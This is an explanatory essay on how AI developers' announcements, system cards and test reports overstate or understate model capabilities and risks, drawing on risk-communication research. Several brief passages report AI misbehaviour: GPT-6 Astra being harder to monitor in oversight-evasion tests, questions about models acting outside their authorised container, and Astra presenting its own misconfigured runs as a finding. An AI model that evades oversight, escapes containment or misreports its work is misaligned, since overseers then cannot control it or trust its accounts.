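# How AI developers understate or overstate what their models can do, and how announcements affect public trust

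## What developers say about new models, and how it can mislead

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Few people outside a developer can examine such a model before its release. Customers, officials and journalists therefore learn what it can do and what harm it could cause largely from the developer, which also wants to sell it.

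An announcement is everything a developer says publicly about a model, from a website post to an executive's aside in a briefing.

### Where the claims appear

Most people who read about a new model read the launch post or a news story based on it. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its new frontier model, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a model for everyday work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the models as a practical improvement, with better results from fewer output tokens, the fragments of text that developers count to measure use. It starts with sections on professional documents, computer use and coding, and covers cybersecurity and safety near the end, just before prices.

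On the same day, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a document reporting its tests of the models' abilities and safety. It has chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's capacity to advance AI research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but rated only Astra High for self-improvement. Critical, the top level, means roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The two documents published that day describe the same software for different readers, such as a customer comparing prices and a bank's security officer.

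A risk report is a developer's periodic written assessment of how dangerous its models are and why. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, explains that a system card accompanies one release, while a risk report covers several models and the protections around them. The latest example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing ends their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed the unreleased Model 2, which appeared stronger than anything it sold. Anthropic acknowledged that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in those in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

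Executives speak more loosely. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on the earlier GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios used in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed test. Brockman presented this as his personal belief and left users to decide whether the model qualified. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious.

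### Understatement and overstatement

A developer overstates when its claims leave the audience thinking an ability or danger is larger than the evidence shows, and understates when its claims or silence leave them thinking it is smaller. Because both depend on what the audience comes to believe, a developer can do either while saying only true things.

Claims about useful ability need different evidence from claims about danger, even when a company makes them together. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent and aligned model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). High scores in coding and science would be evidence that the model is intelligent, but not that it is aligned, which means that it does what people intend.

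Suppose a developer sells a model for running office computer networks. In its launch post, the developer reports that the model repaired 90% of faults unaided, but those faults came from a tidy practice network. In a trial on customers' own networks, which the post leaves out, the model repaired 55%. The developer also writes that its testers "found no evidence" that the model could break into a protected network, but they had tried for only one afternoon, using a version that could not run programs. Every sentence in the post is true, yet it will lead customers to expect too much of the model and security staff to underestimate its risks.

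The invented developer did this by testing two uses of one skill very differently. When a company makes a single claim about that skill, a stronger claim tends to make the model sound both more useful and more dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic launched the same underlying model as Fable 5 for general use and as Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says Mythos 5 has the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. A defender reads that as a reason to apply for access, and a hospital's IT department may read it as a threat. If the claim is too strong, it leads both to overestimate what the model can do.

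### Slant, error and silence

A developer whose announcement misleads people may have intended it, but it may also have been wrong, or have left something out.

*国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, draws on the August risk report to describe an error in Anthropic's protection against biological misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off a classifier, a program that stops a model from producing dangerous biological information. The gap affected about 50,000 outside contractors and some 133 million message exchanges. The setting also switched off logging, so normal monitoring missed the problem for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

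When Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, part of this protection was off, and the company had not noticed. The report's rating for known chemical and biological weapons therefore unintentionally understated the danger. After finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively worsened the rating, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Omissions are harder to interpret. In September the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of its questions about cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. One of those questions was how often in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment meant to hold it. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Samadi notes that OpenAI's safety policy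 allows the company to redact or summarise what it publishes to protect intellectual property or safety. An outsider cannot tell which of these reasons explains a particular omission. But a count of incidents alone would be of little use to an attacker.

Deliberate slant is the hardest to prove, because the accuser needs evidence of what the company believed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the system card for the models that Anthropic released in November. Mowshowitz accepts the company's judgement on biological weapons and, tentatively, its "low" rating for misalignment, but accuses it of gaslighting readers about how far its models speed up its own AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had just estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. According to 吕, Anthropic had in August treated a doubling of overall speed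 as one of its warning thresholds and judged that it had not reached it. Given METR's estimate, the company could honestly place itself below such a threshold, and a critic could honestly find that convenient. The estimate leaves room for slant but is not evidence that the company deliberately slanted its account.

### What each audience gives a developer reason to say

Customers pay for ability, so developers have reason to play it up and to play down anything that gets in the way of customers' work, including safeguards. Anthropic was fairly forthcoming about its safeguards in June. It told customers that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they would trigger for any reason in less than 5% of sessions on average.

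A company selling shares in the United States must tell investors what could go wrong, even though they want to hear that it leads its market. Anthropic filed to sell shares there in October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. The dangers listed include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

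That length doesn't show that the company was candid with everyone. A prospectus deals with losses to shareholders, and listing a danger helps protect the company if they later complain that nobody warned them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little there about the risks to everyone else.

A product's dangers can also serve as evidence of its power. 吕 interprets the August risk report as a signal to investors, shortly before the share sale, that Anthropic was still a leading developer. The disclosure of a stronger unreleased model fits that interpretation, but the year-long gap in the biological safeguards fits it less well, because a lapse doesn't show that the company is ahead.

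Regulators can delay or restrict a product, which gives developers a reason to play down its dangers to them. A developer that expects strict rules to hurt its competitors more than itself has a reason to exaggerate those dangers. Companies have also set some limits on themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers with published safety policies, nine of which set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections. Under OpenAI's policy, a model rated High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. A higher rating takes more time and money, so a company would usually prefer a lower one, and the people who assign the rating work for the company. They don't always favor the lower rating. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the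 release of GPT-6 Astra for more safety testing after determining that the model's cyber abilities could reach Critical.

A developer gains from sounding both reassuring and responsible to the general public, who are users and voters as well as bystanders, but the two call for different tones. It wants rivals to know that it is ahead but not how it got there, so it plays up results and keeps quiet about methods. Attackers want to learn what a model could do for them and where its safeguards are weak, which gives developers a reason to be vague about both. But independent researchers need much the same detail to check a developer's reassurances.

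All of these people can read the same post on the same morning.

### What research on risk communication can offer

Risk communication research studies how statements about hazards affect people's beliefs, their level of worry and their trust in the speaker. Much of it grew out of disputes over nuclear power, and it now also covers food, vaccines and other technologies. Eiser and White (2006) review much of this work in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. In their own surveys on mobile phones and on the redevelopment of old industrial land, people trusted scientists and doctors highly, and business and government much less. Across the literature, people trust those who seem to know the subject, care about public safety and be open. They generally accept that industry knows the subject but doubt that it is open or cares about public safety.

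This plausibly applies to AI. Someone living near a nuclear plant cannot inspect the reactor and has to judge its managers instead, and the user of a frontier model is in much the same position. Eiser and White also report that their main results on trust held for nuclear power, travel vaccinations, computer viruses and the licensing of new drugs.

Bad news about a risk manager often lowers trust more than good news raises it, but this well-known finding, called the trust asymmetry, may not apply to AI companies. Eiser and White presented the same kinds of events as happening in the nuclear industry and in the pharmaceutical industry, which their participants viewed less negatively. They found the asymmetry for nuclear power and the reverse for pharmaceuticals, so applying the finding to AI requires knowing what the audience already thinks of AI companies. Most of the experiments also asked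 about single, hypothetical events, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each launched new frontier models at least twice between June and November 2026.

Eiser and White expect people to suspect a company of bias towards any product it makes money from, and nuclear operators and vaccine makers face that suspicion as much as AI developers do. But a frontier developer, unlike a vaccine maker, might win customers by describing how dangerous its product could be, because the skill that makes a model dangerous may be the one customers are paying for. In the older studies, a warning usually looks like an admission against the speaker's interest, which makes listeners trust the speaker more. They may not trust an AI company more for giving one.

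### Four outcomes of judging a danger

Eiser and White also borrow a scheme from signal detection theory, which grew out of experiments where a person in a dark room says whether a very faint light is on. The person can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, and so can a developer deciding whether to warn about a model. All four examples in the table are invented.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
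|---|---|---|
| **The developer warns** | **Hit.** A developer warns that its model can find serious flaws in hospital software and restricts access. Outside testers confirm it. | **False alarm.** A developer delays a model that seems able to help a novice grow a pathogen. Fuller tests show that its instructions do not work. |
| **The developer reassures** | **Miss.** A developer announces that its model cannot leave its test environment. A month later the model reaches another company's servers. | **All clear.** A developer announces that its model gives would-be poisoners no more help than a library does. Independent trials agree. |

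The experimenter in the dark room knows whether the light was on, but with AI, often nobody knows whether a warning or reassurance was correct. If hospitals repair their software after a warning and no attack follows, the hit will look like a false alarm to anyone who wasn't paying attention. A reassurance can pass for an all clear only because nobody has yet tried to misuse the model. Anthropic's classifier gap doesn't fit neatly in any cell, because the company was wrong about its protection but, as far as its review could establish, no harm resulted.

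Eiser and White suggest that observers notice whether a risk manager gets the answer right, which way the manager leans when unsure (towards "dangerous" or "safe"), and whether the manager is open about the decision afterwards. The lean depends on the harms and benefits of each answer, which are lopsided for a frontier developer. A false alarm loses the company sales for as long as the release is delayed. If the company misses a real danger, the harm can fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

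## Measuring what a model can do before describing it

A claim about what a model can do usually starts with a test. The developer chooses a task, gets the model to attempt it, decides how many attempts to count, compares the result with what people can do, judges whether it crosses a threshold and describes it to the public. At each step, the developer can understate or overstate the model's ability, often without meaning to.

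### Choosing the task

Most tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives some reasons why benchmark scores overstate how much useful work a model can do. Benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train a model for a particular benchmark, as a school coaches pupils for an exam. A customer whose work is hard to grade will then expect too much of the model.

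Benchmarks also become less useful over time. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, but 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. A developer that quoted only the first score would overstate the model's skill with new flaws.

An outdated or easy test can also hide progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later had both models identify every correct answer to each question. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was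 no better at virology than o1.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work testers do to get the best performance from a model. They might provide tools, allow more time, improve the instructions or fix formatting errors that make a correct answer count as wrong. If they do little of this, the model fails at things it could do with more help. This is a serious problem for claims about danger, because people who want to misuse the model can keep working on it for months after testers stop.

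In 2025 a critic of the safety reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that weak elicitation was making models look less capable than they were. For example, on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already obtained 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why.

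Meta's case was more extreme. Other researchers repeated some of its cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. The critic still agreed with Meta that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities, but Meta's tests couldn't support that conclusion.

The critic picked these examples to make a point, and acknowledged that developers had published too little for a systematic study. The examples show that tests at large companies failed to bring out all that their models could do, but not how often this happened.

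AI models can make the same mistake when they do the testing. Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Strong elicitation leads to overstatement when only one side of a comparison gets it. The software vendor MindStudio objects to a chart from OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra that showed the model scoring 99.9% on a reasoning benchmark from the ARC Prize team. Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models on the chart worked under less favourable conditions. The adapter may well reflect how people use the model in ChatGPT, in which case 99.9% is a fair score for Astra. But the chart made the gap between Astra and the older models look like a difference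 between the models themselves, when some of it may have come from the adapter.

### Counting attempts

A model that fails a task once may succeed the next time, so the score depends on how many tries the testers allow. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through a simulated attack on a company network. The model succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it had "completed" the attack. If each attempt independently has a one in five chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A writer could then truthfully report either that the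 model will probably fail on any one attempt or that it will probably succeed at least once in ten.

Which figure to report depends on who will use the model. An attacker can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked and may be able to retry with little effort, so the 89% better reflects the danger. The 20% is the relevant figure for a customer who forwards the model's first answer to a client. Anthropic once planned to count a research task as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve such a model easily. That rule is sensible for a safety test, but using it in an advertisement would mislead customers about how reliably the model does the task.

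### Comparing the model with people

Few readers know whether 60% on a biology test is alarming. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, a strong result that had looked like a routine upgrade without the expert scores.

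They point out that the experts answered the harder version of the virology test and the model answered the easier one, so their comparison favors the model.

The figure for human performance is sometimes an estimate. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, an earlier simulated attack with 32 steps. If a model finished it in two hours, its developer could call the model ten times as fast as an expert, but would be comparing a measured time with an estimated one.

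### Setting the threshold

To call a model safe or dangerous, a developer has to decide what score would count as dangerous. The 2025 critic complained mainly that companies rarely explained how they had decided. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't say what test result would show that they could. Google DeepMind gave no thresholds for its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its biological tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

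A company that hasn't set a danger threshold before testing can see a high score and then set the threshold just above it. A company may also overstate the danger if it treats a high score on written questions about a pathogen as proof that its model could help build a weapon, because answering those questions is easier than growing the pathogen.

Some of this has changed since 2025. The critic was attacking claims that models were not too dangerous. OpenAI has now put both GPT-6.2 models at the top of its cybersecurity scale, so weak elicitation cannot have made that rating too low. Outside evaluators also publish more detailed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The model solved none of the "elite" challenges. It did better on hard challenges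 than on medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for the model. A single average would have hidden both this and the failure on elite challenges.

Elicitation still matters whenever a developer places a model below a capability threshold, as OpenAI did when it rated GPT-6.2 Sol lower than Astra for AI self-improvement.

### Writing the sentence

In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model can fill out online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. It cited a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The figures are good evidence that Astra is faster and better than Sol. They are weaker evidence that Astra can do these tasks reliably, which is how a customer will probably read "can", because it missed more than a quarter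 of the available marks.

Developers need much less evidence to say that a model can do something dangerous than to say that it cannot, because one success may be enough to do harm. The evidence that it cannot should include results from strong elicitation and many attempts.

### What developers left out of their reports

Reed and colleagues checked how much of this process outsiders could see. They used STREAM, a checklist of the details a reader needs to judge a test of a model's chemical or biological abilities. McCaslin had led its development, with advice from people in government, universities and AI companies. Reed's team applied it to the system cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025.

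Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one of the three developers, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. No developer printed an example question, fully described how it elicited the model's capabilities, or named a concrete result that would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. Reed and colleagues accept that some test material is too sensitive to publish, but suggest that readers could learn a good deal from a single question, redacted if necessary.

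Coverage also varied from test to test. No test in the Gemini document even partly met more than 5 of its 19 applicable criteria, and no test in the Claude document met more than 11 of 23.

These were among the most detailed documents of their time, so other developers were probably telling the public less. But all three companies published before STREAM existed, so they could not have followed it. The checklist also measures how much a developer discloses, not how good its tests are. A developer could score well by fully describing a weak test, though readers would be able to see that it was weak.

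### One tie and a 17-point gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on it. Epoch also gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by hand against the requirements it would set for an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable met 82% of these requirements on average and Astra met 65%.

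An editor could put either of these headlines on the findings:

> OpenAI draws level with Anthropic at the top of AI rankings

> OpenAI's best model trails Anthropic's by 17 points on real work

Both descriptions are accurate. A manager choosing between the two models would conclude from the first that either would do, and from the second that Fable was ready for office work and Astra was not. But none of the six models Epoch tested met its standard for employees on any task. Hong and colleagues had explained in October that a task scored at 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would reject the work or send it back for revision. The score also doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to replacing someone, since it may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

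"Real work" is also a broad name for the tasks of one small research group. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Dropping it makes sense if the aim is to track what models still can't do, but it means the average understates how much of Epoch's work models can handle.

Overall index scores can hide differences between models even when everyone agrees on the benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of the two companies' previous models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

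*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used different tasks and ranked a different model first. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, although the paper called it bad at software engineering. OpenAI could quote this result and Anthropic could quote Epoch's, and both come from honest outside tests.

A more useful summary of Epoch's findings would be "The two models score about the same across many benchmarks, but on one research group's own tasks, Fable met 82% of the requirements and Astra met 65%. Neither did any task well enough to hand over."

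### A simulated break-in, with and without its conditions

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulation of a company's computer network, and the hardest that AISI has built. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its attempts, without human help. Here is the result without its conditions:

> GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK's hardest simulated company network in five hours, for $50.

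Many readers would take this to mean that anyone with $50 could hack into a real company the same day. Two news headlines, Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) and Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), came close to this reading. The fastest run took five hours and cost $50. Constantin reports later in the article that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

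The fullest account of the conditions in the press is Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). With the main ones restored, the result becomes:

In November 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than the testers intended.

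A reader of this version will believe that the model can move through a well-built network on its own if nobody is watching and it already has a foothold. The reader will not know whether the model could get in from outside or avoid detection, and AISI doesn't know either. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the simulation.

Leaving out a condition doesn't always make the model sound more dangerous:

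| Condition | What readers may believe if a writer leaves it out |
|---|---|
| The safeguards were off. | Any customer can get the same result from the public version. |
| No security team was responding. | The model can avoid detection and keep its access. |
| A setup error gave extra starting access. | The model can break in from outside. |
| The testers had planted no way in. | The model followed a route that someone had left for it. |
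| The model had no internet access. | A model with internet access would do no better. |

The first three omissions exaggerate the danger and the last two play it down. A company that wanted to reassure people could truthfully write that its model had succeeded only in a simulation where the safeguards were removed, nobody was on guard and the model had a head start. That would make the test sound easy, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt at it, so those conditions alone don't explain the newer models' success. AISI adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. It also describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this test measured.

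Whether safeguards were on is the test condition that people are most likely to misread. The two-sentence abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Testers switch them off to find out what a model is able to do. What a member of the public could get it to do also depends on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had released the model with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested.

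Some news coverage also compared the model's five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network. Thesis9 points out that passing a test and building one are different tasks.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the network's design, responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). That conclusion is reasonable even with all the conditions attached. In April, AISI had reported the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network with a planted way in. Eight months later, it reported that two models had beaten a much harder network that had no planted way in.

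### The least a capability sentence must carry

A sentence about what a model can do needs at least five things: the task, the conditions, the denominator, a comparison and the date.

The denominator is the number of attempts or tasks behind the result, including any that the testers set aside. AISI's "every completed run" covers 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra, because an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. The denominator also limits how much a perfect record can prove. A model that succeeds only 78% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in 12 out of 12 attempts.

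The date of a test matters because models and safeguards change. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and by 17 November OpenAI was selling it with different safeguards.

The developer in the previous section advertised only its model's repairs on a practice network. It could have written (these numbers are also invented): "In May 2026 our model, working unaided, repaired 180 of 200 faults on a practice network and 110 of 200 on customers' own networks, where technicians repaired 170."

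## Choosing how certain a reassurance should sound

When tests of a new model find nothing alarming, its developer still has to decide how certain to sound. It can announce that the model is safe, or only that one set of tests found no sign of one particular danger. The first statement is shorter, and customers will like it better. But if later evidence contradicts it, people may stop believing the developer's other statements too.

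Reassurance backfires mainly when people discover that it sounded more certain than the evidence justified. The British government gave such reassurances for years about a disease in cattle, and an experiment on vaccine announcements gives a rough idea of the harm they do.

### "No evidence" that beef was dangerous

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. The first confirmed British cases date from December 1986, and a year later the government learned that the disease was spreading through feed made partly from other cattle. Nobody knew whether people could catch it by eating beef. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*, the government routinely told the public that there was no evidence that they could and that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, handed his four-year-old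 daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. In February 1994 the Welsh secretary, John Redwood, told Parliament that beef could be "safely eaten by anyone, both adults and children, including patients in hospital". Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament, shows an MP reading that answer back to the government two years later.

In private the government was less sure. From 24 February 1988 ministers knew that some civil servants were worried about a link with human health, but didn't tell the public. Many of the people handling the problem hoped and believed that nobody would ever find a link, and made no plans in case somebody did. Nick Brown, a later agriculture minister, gave this account in a debate recorded in Hansard (2001). He belonged to the rival party, but was summarising the findings of a public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a judge.

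On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people under 42 had a previously unrecognised form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. The government's scientific advisory committee had concluded that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before 1989, when the government banned certain cattle offal from food. Dorrell added that there was still no scientific proof of a link. By February 2001 this form of the disease had killed 86 people.

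Phillips's team reported in October 2000 that the government had not deliberately lied about BSE. They called its campaign of reassurance a mistake, however, and wrote that the campaign's object "was sedation". Ministers and officials had wanted to prevent a panic among shoppers and protect beef exports. Brown told Parliament that the public felt betrayed when the government finally announced the link between BSE and human disease.

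Dorrell insisted in 1996 that scientists had always advised that there was no evidence of a link, and that the controls on beef existed because there might be one. But another MP pointed out that the disease might take ten years to appear in people. If so, a lack of human cases in 1990 was poor evidence that beef was safe, since people infected in the 1980s would still have seemed healthy. Anyone who heard "no evidence" alongside "safe" would have struggled to tell that it was too early to know.

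The reassurance may also have made beef less safe. Phillips found that the government had not explained the possible risk to humans even to the people enforcing the precautions, and that enforcement was too weak. A slaughterhouse inspector who thinks BSE is harmless to people has little reason to be strict about offal. Claims that an AI model is safe also often depend on safeguards, and staff and customers who hear only that the model is safe may not realise that their own checks help keep it safe.

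Even Dorrell, whose statement was fairly careful, dropped a condition during the afternoon. The committee had judged the risk from eating beef "likely to be extremely small", assuming the government carried out the committee's new recommendations. When a fellow Conservative asked Dorrell to remind Parliament that the risk of catching CJD from any source was infinitesimal, he agreed that the risks were extremely low and left out the assumption.

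Harriet Harman, speaking for the opposition, had already accused Dorrell of inadvertently giving "yet more false reassurance". He had quoted the chief medical officer's promise to go on eating beef, and Harman asked whether the officer would feed it to his grandchildren. The committee had not yet given specific advice about children, and Dorrell had asked it to do so that weekend.

The BSE case can't show how much of the lost trust came from the reassurance. People were dying of a disease they had probably caught from food, and many families would have been furious even with a government that had been candid throughout. Separating the effect of the reassurance from the effect of the deaths takes an experiment.

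### One figure or a range

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment they ran in November 2020, before most people had heard how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. They asked 328 UK adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine on the news. One group heard the representative confirm that the vaccine was 60% effective, had "a very good chance" of working for them and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other group heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" drive infections down.

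Both groups then imagined looking up the most reliable research a week later and reading that the vaccine was closer to 40% effective. This figure is outside the range too, so both announcements were wrong.

Participants rated their trust in the representative from 1 to 5, once after the announcement and once after the contradiction. At first the two groups trusted the representative about equally (d = 0.01). After the contradiction, the group that had heard the single figure trusted the representative less than the other group did (d = 0.34).

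Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. Researchers often call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.34 means that a randomly chosen person from the group given the range would trust the representative more than a randomly chosen person from the other group would about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

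Trust fell in both groups, but admitting uncertainty reduced the loss. The paper's test statistics imply that the group given the range lost a little under two-thirds as much trust as the other.

Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further among people who had heard the single figure, but the two groups ended only 0.20 apart, a gap that could be due to chance. People seem to have blamed the speaker for the error more than the vaccine. Batteux and colleagues had found something similar in earlier work on investments. People lost trust in forecasters who had ignored uncertainty, but they didn't withdraw their money. If AI customers behave the same way, a developer could lose credibility without seeing any change in its sales.

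The experiment was small and artificial. Participants imagined everything, including the week's wait, and saw only one contradiction. In real life, many people would have forgotten the first figure or never seen the second. The participants came from an online panel, 71% were women, and their average age was 35. They already had little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic (2.1 out of 5). The announcements also differed in several ways at once, so the range, the explanation for it or the more modest promises could each have caused the result.

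The result may only partly apply to AI. Batteux and colleagues suspect that people tolerated an uncertain announcement because they had come to expect uncertainty during the pandemic. Someone choosing software for an office may be less tolerant and may buy from a competitor that sounds more certain.

### When certainty would pay

The experiment allows a rough calculation. Suppose that sounding certain raises trust at first by an amount G, measured on the same scale as d, and that q is the chance that something later contradicts the statement. If a contradiction costs the speaker who sounded certain an extra 0.34, the expected cost is 0.34 × q. Certainty therefore pays only if

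G > 0.34q.

To be worthwhile, sounding certain has to raise initial trust by more than 0.034 if the chance of contradiction is one in ten, and by more than 0.17 if the chance is even. The researchers detected no gain in the experiment, and with no gain, sounding certain would be the wrong choice unless the chance of contradiction were negligible. But 328 people are too few to measure G, the gain in initial trust, precisely. The results are also compatible with a gain of about 0.2, which would make sounding certain worthwhile until the chance of contradiction reached roughly 60%.

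Developers also reassure people with every launch. If each reassurance independently has a 10% chance of being contradicted, the chance that at least one of four will be contradicted is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

The calculation measures only trust, not what people do while they believe the reassurance, which in the BSE case included eating beef. It also gives all contradictions the same weight, although learning that a vaccine is 40% effective is mild compared with learning that a food has killed people. It gives trust on launch day the same weight as trust a year later, but a company about to sell shares may care mostly about launch day. And q isn't fixed, because a flat denial gives journalists and rivals a reason to look for exceptions.

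There is a further problem with treating trust as the goal. A company whose safeguards are poor ought to lose some.

### Findings that uncertainty costs trust

Batteux and colleagues expected the uncertain announcement to do worse at first, because most earlier research pointed that way. Patients had less confidence in doctors who expressed uncertainty in words. Numerical ranges could make people more worried and less trusting, perhaps because many people expect science to give definite answers and take a range as a sign of incompetence. Some of the same research found that people thought speakers who expressed uncertainty were less competent but more honest. In an earlier experiment on an imaginary pandemic, uncertain announcements lowered trust in the speaker and willingness to be vaccinated, but those announcements were much vaguer, with phrases such as "we are not sure exactly how effective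 it will be".

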